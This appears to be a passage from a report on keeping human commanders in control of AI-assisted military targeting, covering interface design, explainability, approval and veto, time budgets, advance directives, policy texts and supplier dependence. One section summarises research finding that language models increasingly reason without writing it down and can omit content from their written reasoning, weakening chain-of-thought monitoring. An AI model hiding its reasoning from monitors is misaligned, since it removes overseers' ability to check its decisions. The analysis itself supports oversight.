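| Misuse and blind trust | The operator confirms all four boxes without looking at the evidence. | Planted test objects and a log of the evidence that the operator opened |

In the 2021 article, Koch wanted "naturally intelligent and well-trained users" to compensate for blind spots and unreal objects. Users can plausibly catch unreal objects, because a box around a shadow draws their attention to it, but a blind spot leaves nothing on the screen to check. In the 2022 paper, Koch wants the machine itself to detect and compensate for its deficits through "Artificial Self-criticism". But software that misses a covered launcher will often have no indication that it missed anything, so people or a separate system have to search some of the areas without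 boxes. The paper's test plan is a step toward this, since users are to look for vehicles both with and without AI support, for comparison.

Deceiving a sensor can also take much less effort than taking it over. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, notes that small changes to an image can easily fool a neural network. A decoy launcher made of wood and canvas may fool every camera in the area, but it will not emit radar signals, so sensors that measure different things are harder to deceive together. Provenance records do not stop a captured sensor from sending false reports, and the records for those reports may look perfect. Once staff discover the capture, though, they can use the records to find every conclusion that rests on that sensor and recalculate it. An assessment of a truck that stood at 0.94 on two independent reports drops back to 0.80 when one is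 removed.

Koch calls software that helps people question the machine's results "reflective" assistance. He writes that soldiers should not confirm a recommendation "simply based on some kind of 'trust'", without weighing it themselves. In the 2022 design, the operator can open a dialogue for each object. The dialogue shows data from other sources and a magnified image that highlights the parts the software recognised. It also shows which sensor "tipped the scales" and the confidence level for each type of sensor.

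The paper does not specify how to calculate which sensor was decisive. A simple method is to recalculate the probability with each sensor left out in turn. Suppose the odds start even, the camera contributes a likelihood ratio of 4, and the signals receiver contributes a ratio of 2. The probability is 0.89 with both sensors, 0.80 without the receiver, and 0.67 without the camera. The identification therefore depends mainly on the camera, and an operator who notices a tarpaulin in the image knows that the main evidence for it is weak.

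The dialogues are optional, which is a weakness because an operator who trusts the software blindly is the least likely to open them. Making them compulsory would take extra time on every object, including the obvious ones.

### Full access and limited attention

In 2024, Koch and Keisinger narrowed the operator's access from all relevant technical information to selective queries "in critical situations". They concede that this approach reaches its limits when there are too many objects or too little time, and they expect to learn from the demonstrator what "critical" means when targets are dense. Forty trucks would take eight minutes at the 12 seconds per object assumed earlier.

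Arranging information in layers can save the commander's attention. In HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's submarine scenario, the officer first sees a panorama with a box around each vessel, labelled with its distance, its class and the system's confidence in that class. For a vessel the system is unsure about, another view shows which parts of the image supported each possible label. A side panel simulates what could happen if the vessel is a fishing boat, which might collide with the submarine, or a warship, which might attack. The officer notices that the front of the boat raised the military score, zooms in and recognises a harpoon. The submarine then dives to avoid a collision.

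The top layer matters most because it is all that a hurried officer will see. If the designer puts the age of the data in the third layer, most officers will never see it.

Query on demand keeps the screen even emptier and lets an expert go directly to the information they need. It suits a planner with an hour to spare, or an investigator after a wrong strike. But it depends on people knowing what to ask. An operator can ask why the software marked a truck, but is unlikely to ask about a launcher the software missed.

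Alerts show the officer important information without the officer having to look for it. In the submarine scenario, a warning covers the main screen when the software cannot clearly classify a vessel, and it states that a mistake could harm either the submarine or civilians. At the camp, a red overlay blinks when the vehicle turns towards the gate, and stops when the officer clicks on it. Alerts work only for problems that the software can detect. The warning about the whaler appeared because the scores were close, at 28 and 20 percent, but no warning would have appeared if the network had given an unfamiliar boat a score of 95 percent for "patrol boat".

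People who get frequent alerts also learn to click them away. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB want the system to log each click so that reviewers can establish that the officer knew about the new information. But a click shows only that the officer dismissed the alert, perhaps because it was covering the picture. In an inquiry, such a log could even shift blame to an officer who had no time to read the alert.

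Designers should probably organize the information by why people miss it. The top layer should use small marks on the map to show what nobody would think to ask for, such as old data, conflicting reports and unsearched areas. Evidence for a particular object can be one click away. Alerts should be limited to changes that could reverse a decision, such as the discovery that the identification of an approved target depends on a captured sensor.

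### The dispute over explainability

None of this explains how the software's neural network arrives at a score. Koch and Keisinger argue that research can at best turn the black boxes of neural networks into "gray boxes", and Koch considers full explainability a promise that cannot be kept. Systems built from explicit models and rules are explainable in principle, but many become so complex that in practice they are gray boxes too.

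Koch and Keisinger do not find this alarming, because people already deal responsibly with gray boxes such as hunting dogs, horses and colleagues. They argue that people can learn to do the same with machines, given suitable training and interfaces.

Calls for explainability concern developers and certification authorities as well as operators. Schraagen argues that armed forces need to be able to trust AI before they use it, and that this trust comes from sound development and validation. Developers and certification authorities must therefore be able to scrutinise the system, which requires explainability. NATO's principles for military AI include explainability, and the US Department of Defense wants its technical experts to understand the technology and to have data sources and methods they can audit. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB go further and want users to understand how the system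 derived a result, both at each layer of the software and across the layers combined, although they accept that current methods achieve this only to a certain extent. Outside the military debate, Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

Classifiers differ from dogs in ways that weaken the comparison. A handler works with the same dog for years and learns its mistakes, but a software update can change a classifier overnight. Enemies study classifiers to fool them. A classifier also differs from a human colleague, who can answer questions.

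Koch is right that nobody can deliver a full explanation, and a commander can do without one. In the whaler case, the heatmap highlighted the front of the boat but did not show why the network associates harpoons with warships. The officer resolved the question by looking at the picture and recognizing the harpoon. A commander needs evidence that can be checked independently of the network, a record of where that evidence came from, and error rates from comparable conditions. Certifiers and accident investigators need to look deeper to find out whether the same fault will recur. A specification that requires "explainability" without stating who needs it will probably meet neither group's needs.

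### What language-model assistants change

Koch and Keisinger expect chatbots to transform how people use military software. They consider chatbots far better than keyword searches and think a dialogue can make users aware of what they actually wanted to know. This could reduce one weakness of query on demand, because an operator who does not know which menu contains the age of a radar contact can ask the chatbot how old the contact is.

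HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe such an assistant for a reconnaissance vehicle that overlooks a town. It reports an enemy armoured vehicle in a chat window, follows its movements, and answers the operator's questions about it. When the distance is too great to make out movement around the vehicle, the assistant reports this and recommends sending a drone, which finds wounded soldiers. The white paper notes that language models generalise well but are hard to interpret. Engineers can connect a model to a database so that it retrieves documents and bases its answer on them. If the documents are outdated, biased or irrelevant, the advice may be wrong.

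Recent research weakens the case for using language models' plain-language accounts of their reasoning to get around the dispute over explainability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to.

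Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that written reasoning will become a weaker guide as models improve. They found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training makes models better at controlling what they write. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

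These studies show that a model can reach an answer by steps it never writes down. A commander who asks an assistant why it classified the third truck as an SA-22 may get clear and sensible reasons that played little part in the classification. The studies did not test military assistants, and they do not show that a model's written reasons are usually false.

The assistant's answers should therefore link to records outside the model, and ordinary software should check the links. Suppose the assistant writes that two sources, the drone and the ground station, confirm the SA-22. The sentence is fluent and easy to believe, but it repeats the double count. The provenance records would show that both messages rest on observation 17, so there is only one source.

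## Decision authority: approval, refusal and decisions made in advance

A commander can have all the evidence on the screen and still have little control over the decision. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes such a case. At 02:47 a target recommendation arrives with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the commander's legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. An ally supplied the software, and the ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander improvises a procedure, asks the allied staff one question, and authorises the strike. It goes to plan, but the commander keeps thinking about it for six months.

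A figure of 0.94 can come from two independent reports or, as in the earlier example, from one report counted twice, and asking one question by radio may not be enough to tell which. The commander had the formal power to refuse, but whether the approval counts as a decision depends on what else the commander could have done in those 90 seconds.

### What makes an approval a decision

In debates about weapons, this standard is usually called "meaningful human control". Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, trace it to two premises: it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, does not exercise acceptable control either. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, turn this into system requirements. Authorised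 people must be able to reject the system's outputs and see what shaped them, doubtful cases must go to a higher level, and no output may trigger an attack by itself. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), identifies time to deliberate as a further condition.

The ICRC is concerned that one tool may now do work that several people used to do in turn, so that the last person can only approve or reject a finished plan. Suppose the identification, the estimate of civilian harm, the choice of weapon and the timing are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. About 19 percent of plans (1 − 0.95⁴) would then contain at least one mistake, and the commander could only approve or reject all four parts together. A better design would let the commander reject the choice of weapon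 and keep the identification.

Wei and Shu call the power to refuse "contestability" and require that a rejection not break the workflow. In a badly designed system, approving takes one click, while rejecting opens a form and requires a call to headquarters. An operator with three more trucks to check will soon learn to approve. Approving and rejecting should take equal effort, and after a rejection the system should move straight on to the next object.

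Operators can also be penalised later for refusing. A wrong rejection comes to light when the spared launcher shoots down a jet, but a wrong approval may never be discovered if nobody inspects the burnt-out truck and finds that it carried grain. If a force investigates only its own losses, operators learn that approving is safer for their careers. Reviewers should therefore examine samples of both approvals and rejections. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) warns of a related danger, that people who cannot keep up with a fast system may avoid intervening even when things are going badly, because they fear blame for what happens next.

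The system also has to record who decided and on what basis. Wei and Shu want people to be able to trace each output to the model, its version, the data and the rules that shaped it. The Cove proposes a spoken procedure in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising. This exchange is better evidence than a log of clicks, though it does not prove that the commander weighed the warning. According to the ICRC, a legal assessment that relies on a single output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to consider all available information, so the record should name at least one source other than the model.

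Doubtful cases should go to someone with more time or authority. Low confidence should not be the only trigger for referral, because a network can be confidently wrong. The Cove suggests other triggers, such as a high probability of civilian harm or a recommendation from an ally's system. The unit would decide beforehand who gives the second opinion and how much delay to allow. Staff would also flag outputs from recently updated models. The flag would change the paperwork and later review but would not stop the strike, which seems too weak if nobody has tested the model since its last update.

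The easiest condition to implement is that model output alone must not cause an attack. In Wei and Shu's workflow, models produce structured reports instead of commands, and only authorised people can turn a report into an order. Engineers can block the labelling software from the weapon's controls, and inspectors can confirm this by checking the access settings. But read strictly, the condition rules out any weapon that picks its target after launch. A version that allows such weapons would require a named person to have authorised either the particular attack or, in advance, a class of attacks with stated limits.

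Having the authority to approve or refuse an attack does not ensure that the decision is right. In 2015 US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to Madison and colleagues, the forces mistook the hospital for a Taliban target because of inadequate intelligence and poor communication. Someone with the authority to refuse could have saved the hospital only if they had known there was a reason to refuse.

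### Approval before an attack and veto during it

Some systems wait for a person to approve an attack, while others announce the attack and give a person the chance to veto it. If nobody answers, perhaps because the operator is busy or the radio link has failed, only the second kind of system attacks.

Suppose software proposes 80 attacks in an hour, the reviewers have time to check 30, and a fifth of the identifications are wrong. Assume, generously, that the reviewers catch every mistake in the proposals they check. If each attack needs approval, the other 50 proposals lapse, and the force lets about 40 real targets go. If attacks go ahead unless someone vetoes them, the force carries out those 50 unchecked and attacks about ten misidentified targets.

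Whether it is worse to fire wrongly or to hold fire wrongly depends on the situation. When a missile is closing in on a ship, the missile could sink the ship if the system holds fire by default, and the system is unlikely to mistake a civilian vehicle for the missile. Devitt cites countermeasures against a missile attack as a task that may be too fast for people to follow. For trucks parked between civilian buildings, requiring human approval before firing is the better rule.

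A veto also requires enough warning. Suppose the system announces each attack 20 seconds ahead, and the operator needs 18 seconds to respond: 5 to notice the announcement, 12 to open and study the evidence, and 1 to stop the attack. If two announcements arrive together, and the operator notices both at once but lets the first attack proceed, stopping the second takes 30 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late. Anyone who wants one person to supervise several weapons by veto has to make this calculation for the busiest minute, because the average minute will seem to leave enough time.

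Supervising by veto can also be dull. Devitt observes that operators' attention and sense of being in charge fade when an autonomous system does very little for long periods. Approval at least requires the operator to act each time, but it can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Designers can combine approval with a veto. A person first approves the attack and can then cancel it up to the point of no return, as in the example requirement on execution. The veto gives the person a second chance to stop the attack, for instance if a bus turns into the road after the approval.

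### The time budget

If k reviewers share N proposals an hour, each proposal gets

t = 3600k / N seconds.

Two reviewers who receive 80 proposals an hour have 90 seconds for each, the same time the Australian commander had. If a proper check takes four minutes, they can handle only 30 proposals an hour. Checking all 80 properly would take 320 minutes of work every hour, which requires six reviewers.

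If two reviewers each spend a quarter of every hour on breaks, reports and handovers, they can check 22 proposals an hour rather than the nominal 30. Proposals also come in bursts, for example when a convoy appears. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and exponentially distributed check times averaging four minutes, if two reviewers receive 24 proposals an hour, each proposal waits an average of about seven minutes before its check begins. At 15 an hour, the average wait falls to 80 seconds. At 30 an hour, the queue grows without limit.

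The wait and the check both use up time before the latest decision time. At 24 proposals an hour, the operator decides on average 11 minutes after the proposal. By then the operator will be judging an old picture, and a truck in it may have driven off.

Extra safeguards use up the same limited time. If both reviewers have to check every proposal, capacity drops from 30 proposals to 15. If a tenth of the 80 proposals an hour go to a senior officer who needs ten minutes per proposal, each hour's referrals take 80 minutes to review. The Cove has drafted five questions for the legal officer to go through with the commander, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Its example allows 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and answer.

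A requirement on decision authority has to cap the number of attack proposals presented each hour or tie it to the number of reviewers. It could read, "The system shall present at most 15 proposals an hour to each pair of reviewers." A separate requirement would make the remaining proposals expire without an attack. Because selecting the 15 is part of the decision, the commander should choose the ranking criterion and see how many proposals the software has held back.

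Officers may object that an enemy will not observe any such cap, but much of the time reviewers need comes from time the software has saved. Holland Michel cites estimates that searching for, recognising and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours. If software cuts an hour's search to five minutes, adding a four-minute check still leaves the force 51 minutes faster than before. The ICRC, citing US Army guidance from 2016, also notes that slowing down to allow "tactical patience" can reduce civilian casualties.

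This reply works when the software finds the same number of targets sooner. If it finds ten times as many, the force needs more reviewers or must leave some proposals unused. The reply also fails for an SA-22 that is ready to fire, because four to six seconds is too short for a useful check.

### Decisions made in advance

For such cases, people can decide beforehand what the software may do. In the 2024 essay, Koch wants to clarify first whether people can use partly or fully automated drones responsibly, and does not call for a ban on military AI. The essay describes a range from remotely piloted aircraft, with people in control of the whole targeting cycle, through automated swarms to munitions that can wait for hours until a sensor detects a target. Koch notes that armed forces have long used "fire-and-forget" missiles with their own seekers. He considers it legitimate to ask whether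 these should be replaced by AI weapons that people can use responsibly until the final effect. To keep the decision-making superiority that Koch demands, people would have to set the limits of an automatic engagement in advance and be able to overrule it for as long as the link holds.

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for this purpose, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want or refuse in case they can no longer decide. A commander would prepare the control directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. In simulation, they would slow down fast systems until people can follow each step, and speed up slow ones so that people do not get bored watching a voyage that takes weeks.

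The finished directive would describe the weapon or vehicle and the terrain and weather it can operate in. It would state the missions the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would specify which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is responsible for. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and keep a record for the commander to review when contact resumes.

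A signature alone does not make the directive valid. Devitt holds that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and are capable of the task. A commander given only information that suits someone else's agenda does not decide freely. Capability includes reasoning about probabilities and about complicated future situations, and Devitt wants forces to test for both.

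A directive for the drone flight might authorise attacks on SA-22s in one valley, within a 20-minute window, when the display shows a probability of at least 80 percent that the target is an SA-22. That probability is accurate only where SA-22s make up the same share of the trucks as in the developer's test, so the directive should state that share and forbid attacks in regions where it differs.

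The situation is also more likely to change during a longer authorisation. If civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within 20 minutes is about 15 percent. Over six hours it is 95 percent, so a munition that waits that long will probably act in a situation that the commander never saw.

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), a philosophical article, goes further and defends weapons that nobody supervises or can stop after launch. It argues that targeting parameters and other limits set in advance are a form of control and can make such a weapon an extension of the combatant's will. The article distinguishes "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems. A commander who has decided to destroy every SA-22 in a small area would seem to extend their will through the weapon, whereas one who orders software to attack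 whatever threatens the force leaves the software to determine what counts as a threat.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's intent into the whole system. They argue that approval of the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets by then. Requiring approval for every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They instead propose a weighting function, W(f), that turns everything the software might do, A(f), into what it actually does, S(f), where f is the rate of change. Lasting elements such as the commander's intent have low frequencies and pass through intact, while the weighting strengthens or dampens quick reactions to suit the mission and the acceptable risk.

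The article's diagnosis is sound, and it matches the earlier case of planning software that shows a commander one route out of two hundred. The formula is harder to assess because the article does not explain how to measure the frequency of a commander's intent and reports no trial. It also defines S(f) inconsistently, as the resulting behaviour in the text and as the supervisory constraints in its figure caption. A weighting also suits preferences better than prohibitions. A commander may want a drone to take somewhat fewer risks, but a ban on attacking hospitals must be absolute.

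Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, also argue that control cannot depend only on the end of the targeting process. They extend it across the system's whole life cycle, from before development to the review after use, and identify twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns. For the drone, this would include choosing the training images and deciding to fit a stop command, both years before the flight. Such early choices do not replace the operator's authority, but they determine how much of it the operator will have. Control would also include checking the wrecks afterwards and changing the next directive accordingly.

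### Whether a commander can foresee enough

The medical precedent weakens the case for deciding in advance. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives, after some forty years of use, do not improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and doctors find it very hard to hold conversations deep enough to cover what may happen. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that forces can restrict it to a few functions for which planning works. This answers only part of the objection, because a machine that keeps following a plan is dangerous once the plan no longer fits the situation.

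The Battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War shows that the problem can arise without AI. The British plan underestimated the Argentine defenders, and Madison and colleagues describe how the attackers struggled to judge their progress in the confusion. Devitt blames the detailed, phased plan for bringing the British close to disaster. The soldiers could still depart from the plan, but a weapon under a directive can only stop, return or carry on, so the directive must specify which to do when the situation no longer matches it.

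Armed forces already check whether subordinates have understood an order. In what the US Army calls a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission. Madison and colleagues count both among the practices that give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control today. Software can repeat an order word for word, but that would not show how it will carry out the order. A closer equivalent to these briefings would be to run the software through a few hundred simulated missions under the directive and show the commander each attack it made, especially the ones the commander did not expect.

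The ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgement of whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who decides in advance can judge only the harm that is foreseeable at that time, and the ICRC adds that systems based on machine learning are more prone to failures that testers cannot anticipate. Defenders of unsupervised weapons can reply that the commander's judgement remains valid if the weapon is narrowly limited in place, time and target. This is convincing for a torpedo aimed at a warship in empty waters. In a town, the commander would need to know who will be in the street at the moment of attack, which cannot be determined by setting limits in advance.

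Even a good directive might serve mainly to blame whoever signed it. Devitt warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for a system although they had lost both awareness and the ability to act. Under Devitt's conditions, a commander who signed without the relevant facts would not be morally responsible. There might then be no one responsible for the strike, which Koch wants to rule out. A force that cannot give the commander enough information to sign responsibly should not launch the weapon.

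### What official texts require

None of the main official texts sets a number of seconds or reviewers. The Cove compares the wording that Australia's partners use.

| Issuer | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |
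| NATO | Principles of responsible use, 2021, revised in July 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| 42 states | Joint statement to a UN expert group, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

The US directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise this judgment, but the wording above does not require a person to approve each target. Annett and Giordano complain in Breaking Defense that the directive calls for human involvement without explaining how to achieve it. NATO adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which is close to what Koch means by insisting on a responsible "somebody". The statement by the 42 states sets out their position in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN has not adopted it as a rule, and Australia did not join it.

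Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI requires that uses be lawful, follow stated values and have controls in proportion to the risk. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine has not yet turned these requirements into a standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to decide. In practice, commanders who deploy with an ally work to whatever standard the ally has built into the software.

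The same rules of international humanitarian law underlie all these texts: attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. An engineer cannot satisfy these rules by quoting the word "appropriate" in a specification. Someone has to decide, and justify, that four minutes is appropriate for a truck among houses and two seconds for an incoming missile.

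US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed more broadly, at their meeting in Shenzhen, that people should always have a part in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the commitment from the same interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

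The widest of these versions would cover a drone's choice of route, while the narrowest would leave out an attack on a single truck. "Involved" is also weaker than "decides", because merely pressing a button would count as involvement. AsiaOne relies on Bessent's remarks to CNBC and quotes no written text of the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Engineers therefore have nothing in it to test yet.

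### Dependence on a supplier

The company that supplies an AI model can also reduce a commander's authority. Wei and Shu describe several ways this happens without any bad intent. The supplier can build refusals into the model, limit its use by contract, or release an update that changes its recommendations. It can suspend access, and the possibility of suspension gives it bargaining power. Staff may be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and over the years they may come to treat the supplier's limits as normal.

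Wei and Shu had in mind the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the two sides later clashed because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

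NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued in court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would physical hardware. It also reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said the government's actions "profoundly harm Anthropic" and threatened to chill debate on an important issue. The government's argument applies to every large language model, including those of suppliers that accept all lawful uses, because all of them are enormous and opaque.

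The case ran in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause one of them, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. In late August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the other, finding that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticizing the department's views on AI use, according to Fortune (2026).

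On 25 September 2026 the U.S. appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in building Claude further into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

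"Human control" can mean a state's control over its software or a person's authority over a decision, and the dispute separates the two. Wei and Shu define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six elements: the policy for using outputs, the routing of tasks, model versions, constraints, audit records and final approval. A state could control all six and still set its software to attack every object scored above 80 percent without asking anyone. A supplier that refuses to support fully autonomous weapons limits the state's choices but may keep a person in the decision. Wei and Shu ask for both human authority and state control, but neither guarantees the other. Koch's requirement is about the people who decide, so a specification should protect their authority from both the supplier and their own side's automation.

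For the supplier's part of the problem, Wei and Shu recommend making models replaceable. Each model would deliver its results in a common format to a state-owned layer, which would choose the model, apply the constraints, keep the records and pass the case to a person. Their procurement test is whether the mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and they keep the architecture's internal methods secret, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the idea works.

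Replacing a model also takes more work than the diagram suggests. A new classifier has its own errors, and testers have to check its confidence figures again, which took about 350 labelled objects per band in the earlier example. The Cove raises the question of whether states should repeat the legal review of a decision support system whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces its model. A spare model therefore helps only if the force has tested it in advance.

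Until the replacement is ready, the operators may have to work without a model. Suppose a check that takes four minutes with the software's boxes and evidence takes twelve with the raw video alone. Two reviewers could then check 10 objects an hour instead of 30. A force that has planned for this can slow the mission down or bring in more reviewers. If it has not, its commanders may have to accept the supplier's terms even though they have the authority to refuse them.

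## Options: keeping a range of feasible actions open

A commander who refuses a plan has to do something else, even if that is only to wait. A feasible option is an action that the force can still carry out with the time, means and permissions it has. The option set is all the feasible options at a given moment, including doing nothing, waiting with the forces ready, and gathering more information. Planning software can easily leave these three out because they do not look like plans, but they have downsides like any other option. Waiting jets burn fuel, and the enemy may shoot down a drone that goes back for another look.

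Offering the option to delay also changes the mistakes people make. In *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, participants used forecasts to decide whether to close schools. Those who could only open or close a school erred more often towards risk than towards caution, while those who could also delay the opening erred more often towards caution. An officer with a "wait" button may therefore wait too often, so the screen should show the downsides of waiting.

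### How software shrinks the option set

Software can close off an option by failing to generate it, filtering it out, ranking it so low that nobody sees it, or using up the time or resources it needs. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, Swedish Defence Research Agency, 2025) describes a planning tool in which all four can happen. The tool distributes a battalion's platoons over 14 areas to stop an advancing enemy and simulates the resulting battles.

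Sixteen different platoons can be arranged in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. The software starts with 256 widely spread arrangements, then repeatedly alters and combines the better ones. For ten platoons, it examines about 4,500 arrangements, far more than any staff could, but the commander never learns about the rest. Because the software sends every platoon to one of the 14 areas, it never proposes keeping one at the starting point as a reserve. To explore that option, the staff would have to run the software again with fewer platoons.

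The software also filters the options. If a platoon would run into the enemy before reaching its area, the simulation treats the move as illegal, removes the platoon and severely penalizes the arrangement. This is a reasonable default, but a commander might accept an early clash to delay the enemy.

To rank the arrangements, the software gives each a score, where lower is better:

score = 1.1 × R − 0.2 × B

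R is the enemy's remaining combat value at the end, and B is the defenders'. A fully capable armoured battalion has a value of 1. Suppose one plan stops the enemy completely and leaves the defenders with 0.2, while another lets enemy forces worth 0.05 through but leaves the defenders with 0.4. The plans score −0.04 and −0.025, and lower scores are better, so the first plan ranks higher. A commander who cares twice as much about the defenders' losses would double the weight on B from 0.2 to 0.4. The scores would then be −0.08 and −0.105, and the second plan would rank higher. If the screen shows only the top-ranked plan, the person who set the weight has made the choice for the commander.

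Planning also takes time. With ten platoons, the software needs an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. A platoon could drive 3.8 kilometres in that time at the simulation's assumed speed of 30 kilometres an hour. Software can also tie up resources. If it reserves the only tanker aircraft for the plan it ranks highest, every other plan that needs the tanker becomes infeasible before the commander has approved anything.

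A better display can give decision makers options that the software filtered out, ranked too low or never generated, but it cannot restore lost time or fuel.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes filtering information, sequencing options and speeding up commitment as ways to narrow an adversary's choices. The same techniques can unintentionally narrow the choices of a force's own commander. Watson notes in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that this can happen even where formal authority remains intact.

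### Measuring choice: an example with eight plans

Suppose the jets behind the drone are circling near the valley with the four possible SA-22s. Their mission is to destroy a bridge before an enemy column reaches it at 10:40. At 10:00, the staff have eight courses of action. The last column of the table gives the latest decision time for each feasible plan.

| Course of action | Status at 10:00 | Latest decision time |
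|---|---|---|
| Fly around the valley to the north and attack the bridge | Too little fuel | – |
| Fly around the valley to the south and attack the bridge | Too little fuel | – |
| Circle for another hour while the drone checks every truck | Too little fuel | – |
| Attack all four trucks without further checks | Breaks the rules of engagement | – |
| Reach the bridge through a neutral country's airspace | Breaks the rules of engagement | – |
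| Fly high through the valley behind a jamming aircraft and attack the bridge | Feasible | 10:08 |
| Fly low through the valley and attack the bridge | Feasible | 10:15 |
| Attack a supply depot on the near side of the valley instead | Feasible | 10:20 |

The simplest measure is the number of feasible options, which is three. The economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that measuring freedom of choice by counting options follows from three plausible axioms. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

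Pattanaik and Xu call counting "naive", and the problem is clear in the jet example. By the first axiom, a commander who can only take the low route is as free as one who can only attack the depot. If both commanders also gain the high route, they remain equally free by the third axiom, even though the first can still only attack the bridge and the second can now choose between the bridge and the depot. The third axiom should be dropped here because it ignores whether a new option resembles one the commander already has.

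One can instead count distinct outcomes. Both routes through the valley lead to an attack on the bridge, so the three feasible plans have only two outcomes. This is the idea behind "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, propose as a general measure of an agent's control. They treat the path from an agent's actions to what it later senses as a communication channel, and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

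empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the information each provides about the other, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. The eight plans lead to two distinct outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 2, or one bit.

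If the screen shows only the top-ranked plan, the commander has no choice between plans (log₂ 1 = 0 bits). The commander can still refuse and send the jets home. Counting refusal as an outcome raises the figure to one bit for the one-plan screen and to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the screen showing all the feasible plans. A supplier could use this method to claim that every system with a reject button offers a choice, so a specification should state whether refusal counts.

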